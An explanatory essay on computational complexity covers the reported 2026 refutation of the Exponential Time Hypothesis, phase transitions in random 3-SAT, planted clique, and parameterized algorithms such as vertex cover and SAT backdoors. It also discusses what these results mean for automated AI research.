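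The square root comes from the way the method repeats itself. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains Anthropic's version, which has the same bound. The algorithm turns the formula into a network in which every node is linked to every other. Each link carries a string of bits, and each node holds a table of numbers, one for every setting of the bits on its links. The number of solutions can be found by multiplying the matching table entries for each setting of all the bits and adding up the products. To avoid going through every setting, the algorithm rewrites part of the network as a sum of simpler networks, some with minus signs, merges groups of nodes in each, and repeats this on the result. One level of this squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent per bit by √2. Squaring the number of nodes doubles its logarithm,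 so the exponent per bit falls in proportion to one over the square root of that logarithm.

Disproving ETH and SETH also disproved a number of other assumptions. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), every problem that translates compactly enough into 3-SAT now has an algorithm that runs in less than exponential time. One such problem is Independent Set, where the goal is to find a large group of dots in a network with no line between any two of them.

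Other hard problems do not benefit from the new 3-SAT algorithm. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the travelling salesman problem still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same obstacle arises when the dots in a solution must form one connected piece, since a natural translation then uses about n log n variables. The new algorithm saves a factor of √log n / log log n in the exponent, which is less than the factor of log n that the translation adds.

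Many of the older hardness results also survive in slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It says that no method solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent, n log log n / √log n, is larger than n^(1−ε) once n is big enough. Under ETH, finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat map once took about 2^√n steps. Under the weaker conjecture, it takes more than 2^(n^c) steps for any c below one half. Some limits on approximation survive as well, including one for Max-3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Brunner and colleagues show that a *WIRED* headline exaggerated in calling decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

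### Why no program runs faster

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm saves any time. The version that achieves the bound above tries every combination on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. A simpler version in the main text does the same below 2^(10^10) variables.

The number 2^131071 has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Szeider writes that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input that fits in any computer's memory. It is therefore slower than the 1985 algorithm on every formula anyone will ever write down.

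Majdoddin, working with Claude models, compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best known methods and improved several of its steps. This lowered the problem size at which the algorithm starts to outperform those methods, though that size is still far out of reach. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the break-even point fell from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate fell from 2^(2.2 trillion) variables to 2^(8.6 billion). Majdoddin calculates that no algorithm of the same broad design can outperform the best known methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, and argues that a practical algorithm would need a kind of step that no known construction provides.

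So the refutation should change our beliefs about limits, but it doesn't affect what any computer can do. A company that schedules its training runs with a satisfiability solver will get the same schedules as it did in September. The theorem doesn't guarantee practical speedups, and both papers state that nobody should try to run the algorithms.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

Two other well-known barriers fell the same month. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of research had reduced that only slightly. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in an n-point network, which takes about n³ steps by the classical methods. Many theorists assumed that neither exponent could be lowered, and used this to argue that the running times for dozens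 of other problems couldn't be substantially improved either.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The algorithm multiplies a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one but calculates only the needed entries. It uses a method from 1982 but skips every operation that contributes only to unneeded entries.

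One algorithm was enough to break both barriers because theorists had already shown that a fast method for a certain triangle-finding problem would give fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. They had taken this as evidence that finding triangles was hard. Claude's algorithm solved a version of the triangle problem quickly, so the same results gave faster methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems, such as comparing tree-shaped data like RNA structures.

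The savings are minute. For a billion numbers, n² is only 1.7% larger than n^1.9992, and the new algorithm's overheads would far exceed that saving. Even with no overheads, the lower exponent would not halve the work until the input reached 2^1250 numbers. Later algorithms may do better. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026), which had appeared by 17 November, beats n² in a different way and extends the method to sums of any fixed odd number of terms.

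### A proved floor

AI has also established new limits. The one most directly relevant to AI itself concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, because neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n × n matrices, and in 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81. The exponent can't be below 2 because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

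The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. OpenAI's October result had shown that 9/4 is achievable, and on 24 November the company released a proof that no lower exponent is. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof, which works by contradiction. If a faster method existed, one could use it to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network needed fewer resources than a separate theorem allows. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) already builds on the result.

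Unlike ETH, this lower bound is proven. It also applies at ordinary sizes, since multiplying the matrices by arithmetic operations takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n of at least 2. With n = 10,000, that comes to 500 million. The schoolbook method uses a trillion multiplications, 2,000 times as many, so the theorem does not rule out a large improvement at that size.

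The room for improvement is hard to use because the time it takes to train a real model depends on much that the exponent leaves out. A method with a better exponent can still be slower on matrices of practical size, and chips also spend time moving numbers in and out of memory. The floor applies only to each multiplication of two general matrices, so a future design could still need fewer multiplications, or use matrices with a special structure that take less computation to multiply.

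### What broken conjectures are worth

The evidence for ETH and the other refuted conjectures was mainly that good researchers had tried for decades to find faster algorithms and failed, and such evidence now looks weaker than it did. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach to matrix multiplication, starting from different identities, without success. Refuting ETH also doesn't require especially advanced techniques. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports an 18-page, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT to explore ideas but credit themselves with the main ones. Anyone who predicts that AI progress will stall at a conjectured barrier should be less confident than a year ago, and the belief that P and NP differ rests partly on the same kind of evidence.

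Proofs that don't depend on a conjecture also give the argument little support. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that the known limits on general computation are weak, since no one had proved for any problem in NP that the number of logic gates must grow faster than the length of the input. Zhou does cite such a proof, by Weis, and extends it to some versions of satisfiability, but growth faster than the input can still be far slower than exponential. The autumn's work also separated VP from VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. That result limits how efficiently certain polynomials can be computed with arithmetic operations, but it doesn't apply to programs in general.

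None of this makes hard instances easy. For 3-SAT, 3SUM and shortest paths, the new algorithms slow the growth of running time only at input sizes nobody will reach, or only slightly. The best worst-case algorithm for the travelling salesman problem is no faster than it was before October. Fortnow notes that faster-than-exponential algorithms for everything in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and the new results come nowhere near that. An AI that had to find the perfect layout for an arbitrary chip would still be stuck, so the effect of hardness on the research loop depends on how often the AI meets instances that are hard in practice.

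## Why do some random problems suddenly become hard?

Computer scientists study typical difficulty by generating problems at random and measuring how long programs take to solve them. For some problems, the difficulty rises sharply within a narrow range of settings. Physicists call this kind of abrupt change a phase transition, as when water freezes. If AI research had such thresholds, automated research could progress well for years and then slow down abruptly, and extra chips might barely help.

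### Random 3-SAT

A random 3-SAT formula has n variables and m clauses. Each clause contains three different variables picked at random, and a coin toss for each one decides whether it is negated. The ratio m/n, the number of clauses per variable, matters most. The formula has many solutions when this ratio is low and none when it is high.

A short calculation shows that solutions must run out eventually. Three variables have eight possible settings, and a clause rules out exactly one of them. So any particular choice of values for all n variables satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. Since there are 2ⁿ choices, the expected number of solutions is

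2ⁿ × (7/8)^m = (2 × (7/8)^(m/n))ⁿ.

The expression in brackets equals 1 when m/n is ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Above that ratio, the expected number of solutions shrinks towards zero as n grows. The probability that a formula has a solution can't exceed that expected number, so almost every large formula with a ratio above 5.19 has none. With 1,000 variables and a ratio of 5.3, at most about one formula in two million has a solution.

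In fact, solutions disappear much earlier, at a ratio of about 4.27. The calculation doesn't show this because a tiny minority of formulas have so many solutions that they pull up the average. With 1,000 variables and a ratio of 4.5, the expected number of solutions is about 10⁴⁰, yet nearly every formula has none.

Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured in 1992 that random k-SAT, with k variables in each clause, has a fixed threshold ratio of clauses to variables for every k, below which almost every large formula has a solution and above which almost none does. They proved this for k = 2, where the threshold is 1. Ehud Friedgut later proved that the change happens within an ever narrower range of ratios as the number of variables grows, but he did not rule out that the range itself keeps shifting. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, proved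 the conjecture for every sufficiently large k. G. Carenini proved all the remaining cases, including 3-SAT, in 2026. OpenAI's October release contained a second proof, which Gamarnik (2026) rewrote for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*.

The 3-SAT threshold of 4.267 is a prediction that has been only partly proved. Physicists arrived at it by estimating how many separate groups of solutions survive as clauses are added. *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026) proves that the threshold is no higher than 4.26678, but no one has proved a matching lower bound. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (Panchenko, 2026) gives an exact formula for the threshold, but whether that formula agrees with the physicists' prediction for every k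 is an open problem.

The number of frozen variables, a quantity in Gamarnik's proof, helps explain why the change is so sudden. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every solution. A new clause can eliminate all the remaining solutions only if its three variables are all frozen and each has the wrong value for that clause. If half of the variables are frozen, this happens with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Such a formula would become unsatisfiable after at most 64 more clauses on average, regardless of how many variables it has.

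### Where solvers struggle

Random problems are also hardest to solve near the threshold. Peter Cheeseman and colleagues described phase transitions of this kind in 1991, and a year later David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque tested practical algorithms on random 3-SAT and found a pattern known as easy-hard-easy. Much of random k-SAT's popularity is due to those experiments, according to *The Asymptotic Order of the Random k-SAT Threshold*. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, reproduced the pattern with the solver MiniSat on 75-variable formulas. The median number of guesses MiniSat needed was low at small ratios, peaked near 4.26, and then fell.

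A solver of this type guesses the value of a variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. With few clauses, most guesses lead to a solution. With a great many clauses, contradictions appear after only a few guesses, so the solver can rule out many combinations at once. Near the threshold, solutions are rare or absent, but the solver has to make many guesses before it reaches a contradiction.

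A sharp threshold isn't enough to make a problem hard, though. Solutions to random 2-SAT disappear just as abruptly, yet a polynomial-time method solves every 2-SAT formula, including those at the threshold. In 1999, Rémi Monasson and colleagues proposed that hardness depends on the type of transition, and that in hard problems a large share of the variables freezes all at once.

That can't be the whole explanation either. In *The Overlap Gap Property*, Gamarnik (2021) points out that when k is large, every known fast algorithm stops working well below the satisfiability threshold.

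### Solutions in distant clusters

For large k, solutions exist up to about 2^k ln 2 clauses per variable, while the best known search algorithm works up to about 2^k ln k / k. Taken at face value for k = 20, these large-k approximations give about 727,000 and 157,000. Between the two, almost every formula has solutions, but nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't help, since they save time only on formulas too big for any computer.

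The problems become hard at roughly the ratio where the solutions split into separate clusters. At low ratios, changing a few variables at a time can turn almost any solution into almost any other without violating a clause. At higher ratios, nearly all the solutions lie in separate clusters. Getting from one cluster to another means changing a fixed fraction of all the variables, and every route passes through assignments that violate many clauses. An algorithm that sets variables one by one can easily choose values from different clusters that no single solution combines.

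For years, clustering offered a plausible hypothesis about hardness but no proof (*Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, 2025). The argument has a gap because this kind of clustering describes nearly all solutions, not all of them. An algorithm doesn't pick its solution at random, so it might find one of the exceptions.

A stronger condition, the overlap gap property, removes the exceptions. A problem has this property if any two good solutions are either close together or far apart, never in between. Stable algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when the problem changes slightly, fail on these problems.

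The proof works by contradiction. It replaces the clauses of a random formula one at a time until none of the originals is left, runs the algorithm after every replacement, and compares each answer with the first. The distance between the answers starts at zero and ends up large, because the final formula is unrelated to the original. A stable algorithm's answer changes only slightly at each step, so the distance must pass through the middle range at some point. But if the gap also holds between solutions of partly changed formulas, no two solutions are ever separated by a distance in that range, so at least one of the algorithm's answers must be wrong. For random k-SAT, the proofs that come closest to the algorithmic barrier use the same idea but compare several solutions at once instead of two.

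This argument rules out many algorithms at once, including some quantum algorithms and those that set each variable by looking only at nearby clauses. Researchers have used other methods to show that a few popular algorithms also fail. He, Li and Yang (2026) report in *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* that broad families of methods stop working at or before a constant multiple of the clustering threshold, but it is still unknown whether this is true of all polynomial-time algorithms. They used an approach suggested by ChatGPT to sample solutions almost uniformly at random, faster than before. Their method works up to 2^k/k¹⁶ clauses per variable, which is well below the barrier.

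The overlap gap property doesn't guarantee that a problem is hard. The problem of finding the shortest path through certain random networks has the property, but textbook methods solve it quickly. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) treats this counterexample as settling the general question. The argument for hardness doesn't apply to shortest-path methods because they aren't stable. Making one road slightly longer can switch the best route to a completely different one. Earlier counterexamples relied on algebra. For instance, if each clause is a linear equation, the elimination method taught in school finds a solution regardless of how the solutions are arranged.

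It is also unclear how much of this applies to 3-SAT, because the theorems about search barriers concern large k. For small k, Gamarnik considers it entirely possible that survey propagation, an algorithm derived from physics, solves random formulas efficiently. So the theory of hardness is least complete for the best-known example of a hard random problem, 3-SAT at 4.27.

### A hidden clique

The planted clique problem shows more clearly the gap between what the data determine and what fast methods can find. Suppose a club has a million members, and each pair know each other with probability one half. A clique is a group in which everybody knows everybody else. In a club of n people, the largest clique that arises by chance has at most about 2 log₂ n members, or roughly 40 here. Now suppose someone secretly picks some members and introduces them all to one another. The problem is to tell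 whether this has happened and to find the group.

If the hidden group has 100 members, the data are enough to identify it, because chance would almost never produce a clique that big. Checking every group of about 40 would find it, but there are about 10¹⁹² such groups.

A faster method is to look for people with unusually many acquaintances. The average member knows about 500,000 others, and this number typically varies by around 500 by chance. Belonging to a hidden group of 100 adds only about 50 acquaintances, too few to distinguish from chance, while belonging to a hidden group of 5,000 adds about 2,500, which makes its members easy to identify. Better algorithms combine weak signals from many people, but the hidden group still has to be comparable in size to √n, which is 1,000 here.

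Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, pushed the size down within that range. The previous best method that runs in about n² steps needs a clique of 0.61√n members. Theirs needs 0.332√n and takes about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices, or roughly n^2.37 steps by the fastest method known when they wrote in September. Running time rises quickly for smaller cliques. By their bounds, going from a clique of 0.2145√n to one half that size raises it from n^2.79 to n^3.72. In the club, finding a group of 107 instead of 215 takes about 360,000 times as much computation, so having ten times as many chips would hardly help.

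The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time method works when the clique is much smaller than √n, such as n^0.49. The evidence for it is decades of failed attempts and proofs that several restricted classes of algorithm fail. The conjectures disproved in October had similar evidence behind them. Cryptographers still rely on the planted clique conjecture. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026), for example, builds public-key encryption on a version of it.

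No one could have predicted this from NP-hardness. In the worst case, if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a clique within even an enormous factor of the largest one. But in a random network with nothing planted, a very simple method that adds one person at a time finds a clique of about log₂ n members, half the maximum. In 1976, Richard Karp challenged others to do better, and Gamarnik calls the lack of progress since then embarrassing.

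### The low-degree conjecture

Researchers have tried to turn scattered evidence about problems like planted clique into a general rule. Many fast tests for hidden structure count small patterns. Counting the acquainted pairs in the club gives a polynomial of degree 1, because each term depends on one pair. Counting triangles gives a polynomial of degree 3. In many problems, low-degree polynomials do about as well as the best known algorithms.

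In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that this holds generally. The conjecture is usually stated for a hidden structure that is symmetric across all members of the network. Under the conjecture, if polynomials of degree slightly above log n can't distinguish the structure from pure chance, then no polynomial-time algorithm can do so once random noise is added to the data. The noise rules out algebraic methods such as Gaussian elimination, which can fail when a few entries are wrong.

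The conjecture has failed in stages. Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, refuted the original version, but their example relied on how the conjecture defined noise, and they suggested a repair. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a broader version, which predicts longer running times when polynomials of higher degree fail. In its example, polynomials fail at every degree up to a fixed power of n, so the conjecture predicted a nearly exponential running time, but an algorithm succeeds in n^O(log n) steps. That is still slower than polynomial time, so the standard version stood until July 2026.

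*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then disproved the standard version of the conjecture. Mao builds a network from an error-correcting code so that any small set of links looks exactly like coin tosses, which means that counting small patterns can't distinguish it from a random network. But a table computed from part of the network has fewer independent columns than it would by chance, and a test can detect this in about n² steps. The test still works after a small amount of noise is added.

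These counterexamples are artificial, and none provides a way to find a small planted clique. But they show that a problem can be easy for an algorithm that uses its hidden structure, even when no simple statistic can distinguish the problem's data from random data. Researchers can use evidence from low-degree polynomials to predict which methods will fail on a problem, but not to establish that the problem is intractable.

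### Language models on random 3-SAT

Several groups have used the 3-SAT threshold to test whether language models reason. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), tested models on formulas of at most ten variables, some presented as puzzles about choosing a menu that meets every diner's preferences. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models did well at low and high ratios of clauses to variables but fell to about 10% accuracy near the threshold. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did better near the threshold than the others did on easy formulas. Its written reasoning resembled a solver's search, with guesses and backtracking.

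Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas. Most of the models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so they scored well at low ratios, where that is true, and close to zero at high ones. To remove this bias, the researchers paired nearly identical formulas, only one of which had a solution, and gave credit only when a model got both right. Random guessing would score 25% on this test. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50, where about four in five of its runs timed out.

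These failures depend more on the models than on the threshold. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) compared two families of unsatisfiable formulas with nearly the same ratio of clauses to variables. On the largest formulas, a standard solver met about 51 times as many contradictions in one family as in the other. Three open-weight language models showed no consistent difference. Two did better on the family that was easy for the solver, by 20 and 17 percentage points, and the third did worse on it by 32. In a separate test on five formulas, renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses cut one model's accuracy from 100% to about 7%, a drop that theories of search difficulty would not predict.

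GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about today's models. They are also weak evidence about automated research, because an agent with a 3-SAT problem can run a solver. It can also improve the solver. According to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), language models helped optimise the program that won the 2025 SAT Competition.

The AI system in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) produced 414 solver designs for formulas with a ratio of 4.3 and a planted solution. A design that looks fast at 100 variables may do badly beyond 1,000, and testing at large sizes can take too much compute. AI researchers face the same problem when they choose between model architectures based on small training runs.

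### Could AI research have a threshold?

All these theorems concern problems drawn from a precisely defined distribution, and most of the hardness results concern specific classes of algorithms. To apply them to AI research, we would have to treat a research problem as something like a random formula. The variables might be an engineer's design choices, and the clauses might be the speed, memory and accuracy requirements that a design must meet. Even then, a threshold would slow the research loop only if several other conditions held.

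The requirements would have to be nearly independent of one another, as random clauses are. Real engineering problems tend to have more structure, and solvers usually handle formulas from practical problems much faster than random ones. The number of requirements per free choice would also have to rise as AI improved. This could happen when a company keeps refining a design after making the main choices. A new kind of chip or architecture would add new choices and bring the ratio back down.

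For the threshold to matter in practice, near misses would also have to be nearly worthless. Panchenko proves that above the satisfiability threshold, even the best assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses, but just above it that fraction is close to zero. A company that accepts designs meeting 99% of their requirements might not notice crossing the threshold. Accepting near misses helps less where even good approximations seem hard to find, as with cliques in random networks.

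Training a neural network resembles these random problems more closely than most research does. In one simple case, a perceptron, the simplest neural network, has to classify random examples using weights that can only be +1 or −1. The examples act as clauses, and the ratio is the number of examples per weight. Theory suggests that almost all solutions are isolated, far from any other, and *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) shows that stable methods can't reliably find them. Training can still succeed because some algorithms find the rare solutions that lie close together. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) describes methods designed to favour regions where such solutions lie. These results cover simple networks and artificial data, so they don't show a threshold in the training of language models, let alone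 in research as a whole.

Finally, researchers would have to be confined to methods that the barriers block. An agent that keeps adjusting the same few settings, as some did on the nanoGPT speedrun, behaves somewhat like a stable algorithm. If such a barrier existed, very different methods should stall at about the same level, and extra compute should barely help any of them. Before Brunborg's lookup table, the small improvements to the nanoGPT record might have looked like such a stall to the people working on it.

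## What kind of structure makes a hard problem easy?

Random formulas have little structure for an algorithm to exploit, because their clauses are chosen at random. Engineering problems usually have some, and theorists in a field called parameterized complexity study how much it helps. They describe a problem by its size n and a parameter k that measures some feature of it, such as how large the solution may be or how tangled the connections are. An NP-hard problem can be quite easy when k is small, even if n is very large.

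### Removing 20 packages

Suppose a company uses 10,000 software packages, and some pairs of them conflict. An engineer wants to know whether removing at most 20 packages would end every conflict. If each package is a dot and each conflict is a line between two dots, the task is to pick at most 20 dots so that every line touches at least one of them. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Trying every set of 20 packages is infeasible, since there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ of them.

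But in any conflict, one of the two packages must be removed. The engineer can pick a conflict, try removing each package separately, and repeat this for the conflicts that remain. With two options at each of 20 removals, there are at most 2²⁰ sequences to try, or about a million. If each takes about 10,000 steps to check, the whole search takes about 10¹⁰ steps, which a computer doing a billion steps per second finishes in about ten seconds.

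Trying every set takes on the order of n^k steps, or 10⁸⁰ here if we count each set once for every order in which its packages can be picked. The branching method takes about 2^k × n steps. Doubling the number of packages doubles the work of branching but multiplies the work of trying every set by about a million.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × n^c, where the constant c doesn't depend on k. The function f can be any computable function, so a problem can be fixed-parameter tractable and still take too long to solve in practice. *Exact Algorithms*, a set of lecture notes, describes 2^k as reasonable, k^k as less so, and a double exponential as terrible. For k = 20, 2^k is about a million, k^k is about 10²⁶, and the double exponential 2^(2^k) has 315,653 digits.

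An algorithm can often shrink a problem before searching, a technique known as kernelization. If a package conflicts with more than 20 others, the engineer has to remove it, because keeping it would mean removing all of those others. In the worst case, no package has that many conflicts, and all 20 removals are still available. Each package then conflicts with at most 20 others, so 20 removals can end at most 400 conflicts. If more than 400 conflicts remain, or more than 420 packages still have one, 20 removals are not enough. Otherwise the engineer can ignore every package without a conflict and search among the rest, of which there are at most 420. This takes about 440 million steps instead of ten billion. The limit would still be 420 for a company with ten million packages. Every fixed-parameter tractable problem has a procedure that shrinks it to a core whose size depends only on k, although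 for some problems the core is enormous.

### Chains, trees and compilers

The parameter can also describe how the parts of a problem connect. Suppose a design has 100 parts with four versions each, and each part has to fit only the next one. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible designs, but an engineer can find the best one without checking them all by going along the chain and recording, for each version of the current part, the best choice of earlier parts. Each link needs 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons, so the whole chain needs about 1,600.

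The same method works on trees, which branch but have no loops. Where there are loops, the engineer has to keep track of several parts at once. Treewidth is roughly the number of parts the engineer has to track at once when working through them in the best order. The work grows exponentially with treewidth but only in proportion to the total number of parts.

Compilers are one case where this matters in practice. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a memory allocation close to the best one for arbitrary programs. But in 1998 Mikkel Thorup proved that programs without "goto" jumps, which include most modern code, have control flow with a treewidth of at most 6. A compiler can therefore allocate the chip's fast memory for any such program using at most four times the minimum number of slots. Programmers had given up "goto" mainly to make code easier to read.

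### The clique problem and W[1]

Now suppose most pairs of packages conflict, and the engineer wants to find a clique of 20 mutually compatible packages. Without a parameter, vertex cover and clique describe the same problem, because the packages left after a successful removal are all compatible. The difficulty depends on whether the number of packages to remove or the number to keep is small. Keeping 9,980 compatible packages means removing 20, which is easy, but finding 20 compatible packages means removing 9,980, and the branching method would need to try up to 2^9,980 sequences.

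Nobody has found an algorithm for clique that runs in time f(k) × n^c. W[1] is the class of problems that a fixed-parameter translation can turn into clique, and FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. The field's central conjecture is that FPT and W[1] differ, which means that clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. The slides of *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* call this the Engineers' Hypothesis. They also give an equivalent Theorists' Hypothesis, about a machine that can guess among many options at every step. It holds that no fixed-parameter algorithm can tell whether some series of guesses makes the machine stop within k steps. The theorists' version is perhaps easier to believe, since the machine can run any program and a fast algorithm would need a shortcut that works for arbitrary code.

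If P equals NP, then FPT equals W[1], but nobody knows whether the reverse holds. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* (Bottesch, 2018) argues that proving FPT and W[1] differ would be considerably harder than proving P and NP differ. A computer can replace log n bits of guessing by trying all n possibilities. If FPT and W[1] differ, no polynomial-time method can replace the guessing for every problem once the number of bits exceeds log n by a factor that grows without limit, however slowly. The conjecture that FPT and W[1] differ is therefore a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and it could be false even if P ≠ NP is true.

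### What the fall of ETH changed

ETH implied that FPT and W[1] differ, so its refutation in October 2026 removed one reason to believe that conjecture without disproving it. Bottesch explains that ETH is equivalent to the claim that FPT differs from M[1], a class inside W[1]. The refutation therefore means that every problem in M[1] is fixed-parameter tractable. In 2018 Bottesch took the similarities between M[1] and W[1] as a sign that the conjecture about W[1] was nearly as strong as ETH, which is less reassuring now. But no one has shown that clique belongs to M[1].

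A more precise result about clique has lost its support because it depended on ETH. If ETH held, no algorithm could find a clique of k members in time f(k) × n^o(k), so the exponent of n had to grow at least in proportion to k. The conjecture that FPT and W[1] differ implies a much weaker limit. It would allow a running time of n^(log log k), for example, which is about n^2.1 when k = 20. Even if the conjecture is true, the engineer might therefore be able to find 20 compatible packages among 10,000 in about 280 million steps. No such algorithm is known, and Lance Fortnow noted on the Computational Complexity blog that the failure of ETH doesn't make its implications false.

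Theorists have since found a smaller constant in the exponent. The classic method counts k-cliques in about n^(ωk/3) steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. With ω = 9/4, that is n^(0.75k). According to Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof (2026), in *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^5.97) time and O(log n) space*, Vassilevska Williams and Zamir have lowered the 0.75 by a small constant for all sufficiently large k. The exponent still grows in proportion to k. For 20 packages out of 10,000, an exponent of 15 means 10⁶⁰ steps, and the search would still be infeasible with a slightly smaller constant.

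The classic method stores huge tables, so Jabal Ameli and colleagues wanted to save memory as well as time. Their algorithm, whose main construction came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, counts groups of six in n^5.97 steps with hardly any memory. For n = 10,000, that is about a quarter less work than exhaustive search, ignoring overheads. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) beats exhaustive search on a harder version of the problem, in which compatibility depends on three or more members at a time, but there too the exponent is proportional to k.

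Specialists have proposed several replacements for ETH. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues favour, rules out improving the 2^k in vertex cover to something like 2^(k^0.99). It is too coarse to distinguish 2^k from k^k, so Stefan Szeider proposed a separate hypothesis about a k × k grid. Each row is a component with k versions, and the task is to choose one version of each component so that every pair fits together. There are k^k possible designs, or ten billion for ten components with ten versions each. Szeider conjectures that no algorithm improves on this by more than a constant factor in the exponent. If true, this restores the lost bound for clique. As with ETH, the main evidence for it is that nobody has found a faster algorithm.

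Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, examines which lower bounds follow from the central conjecture alone. Many of the old ones do, and Molter proves seven more by describing a clique in very few bits. Fourteen bits are enough to number 10,000 packages, so a formula with 280 variables can describe any choice of 20. For every conflicting pair, clauses forbid choosing both. Suppose a solver handled such formulas in less than exponential time, and we could calculate how large a formula must be for any given saving. Once n, the number of packages, was large enough, the exponential part of the solver's running time would be at most n steps, and clique would be fixed-parameter tractable. So if the conjecture is true, no such solver exists. The October algorithms don't contradict this, because they need clauses of a fixed length, while these clauses contain 28 variables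 each and get longer as n grows.

The branching search for vertex cover and the algorithms for graphs of small treewidth are proven and don't rely on ETH. Only the lower bounds were ever in doubt, so structure is as useful as it was before October.

### Why solvers succeed on industrial formulas

Satisfiability solvers can handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, yet they can fail on random formulas near the threshold with fewer than a thousand. When its guesses lead to a contradiction, a modern solver backs up and also adds a clause forbidding the combination of guesses that caused it. These added clauses help far more on industrial formulas than on random ones, so industrial formulas must contain some structure that random ones lack.

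In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman suggested that the structure might be a small set of decisive variables, which they called a backdoor. Once these have the right values, simple reasoning settles the rest without any search. In a logistics planning problem with 6,783 variables, they found a backdoor of only 12. Given those 12, a solver would need to try at most 4,096 settings. But there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783, so a solver can't try them all. Instead it uses rules of thumb to choose which variables to set first, and restarts often to improve its chances of reaching the decisive ones early.

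Some backdoors are easier to find. In the five-clause 3-SAT formula from the start, every clause contains a or b, sometimes negated. Once a and b have values, each clause is either satisfied or has at most two variables left, so what remains is an easy 2-SAT problem. With a true and b false, only two clauses are not yet satisfied. One requires d to be true, and the other, now "not-c or not-d", then requires c to be false.

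Finding a few variables that touch every clause of a 3-SAT formula is vertex cover with triples instead of pairs. In *Lower Bounds*, Bläsius classifies this problem, called 3-Hitting Set, as fixed-parameter tractable. A search for k such variables can branch on the three variables of an untouched clause at each step, so it tries at most 3^k sequences, or about 3.5 billion for k = 20. But in a random formula near the satisfiability threshold, the average variable occurs in only about 13 clauses. Touching every clause takes a fixed share of the variables, so k grows with n and the advantage of a small k disappears.

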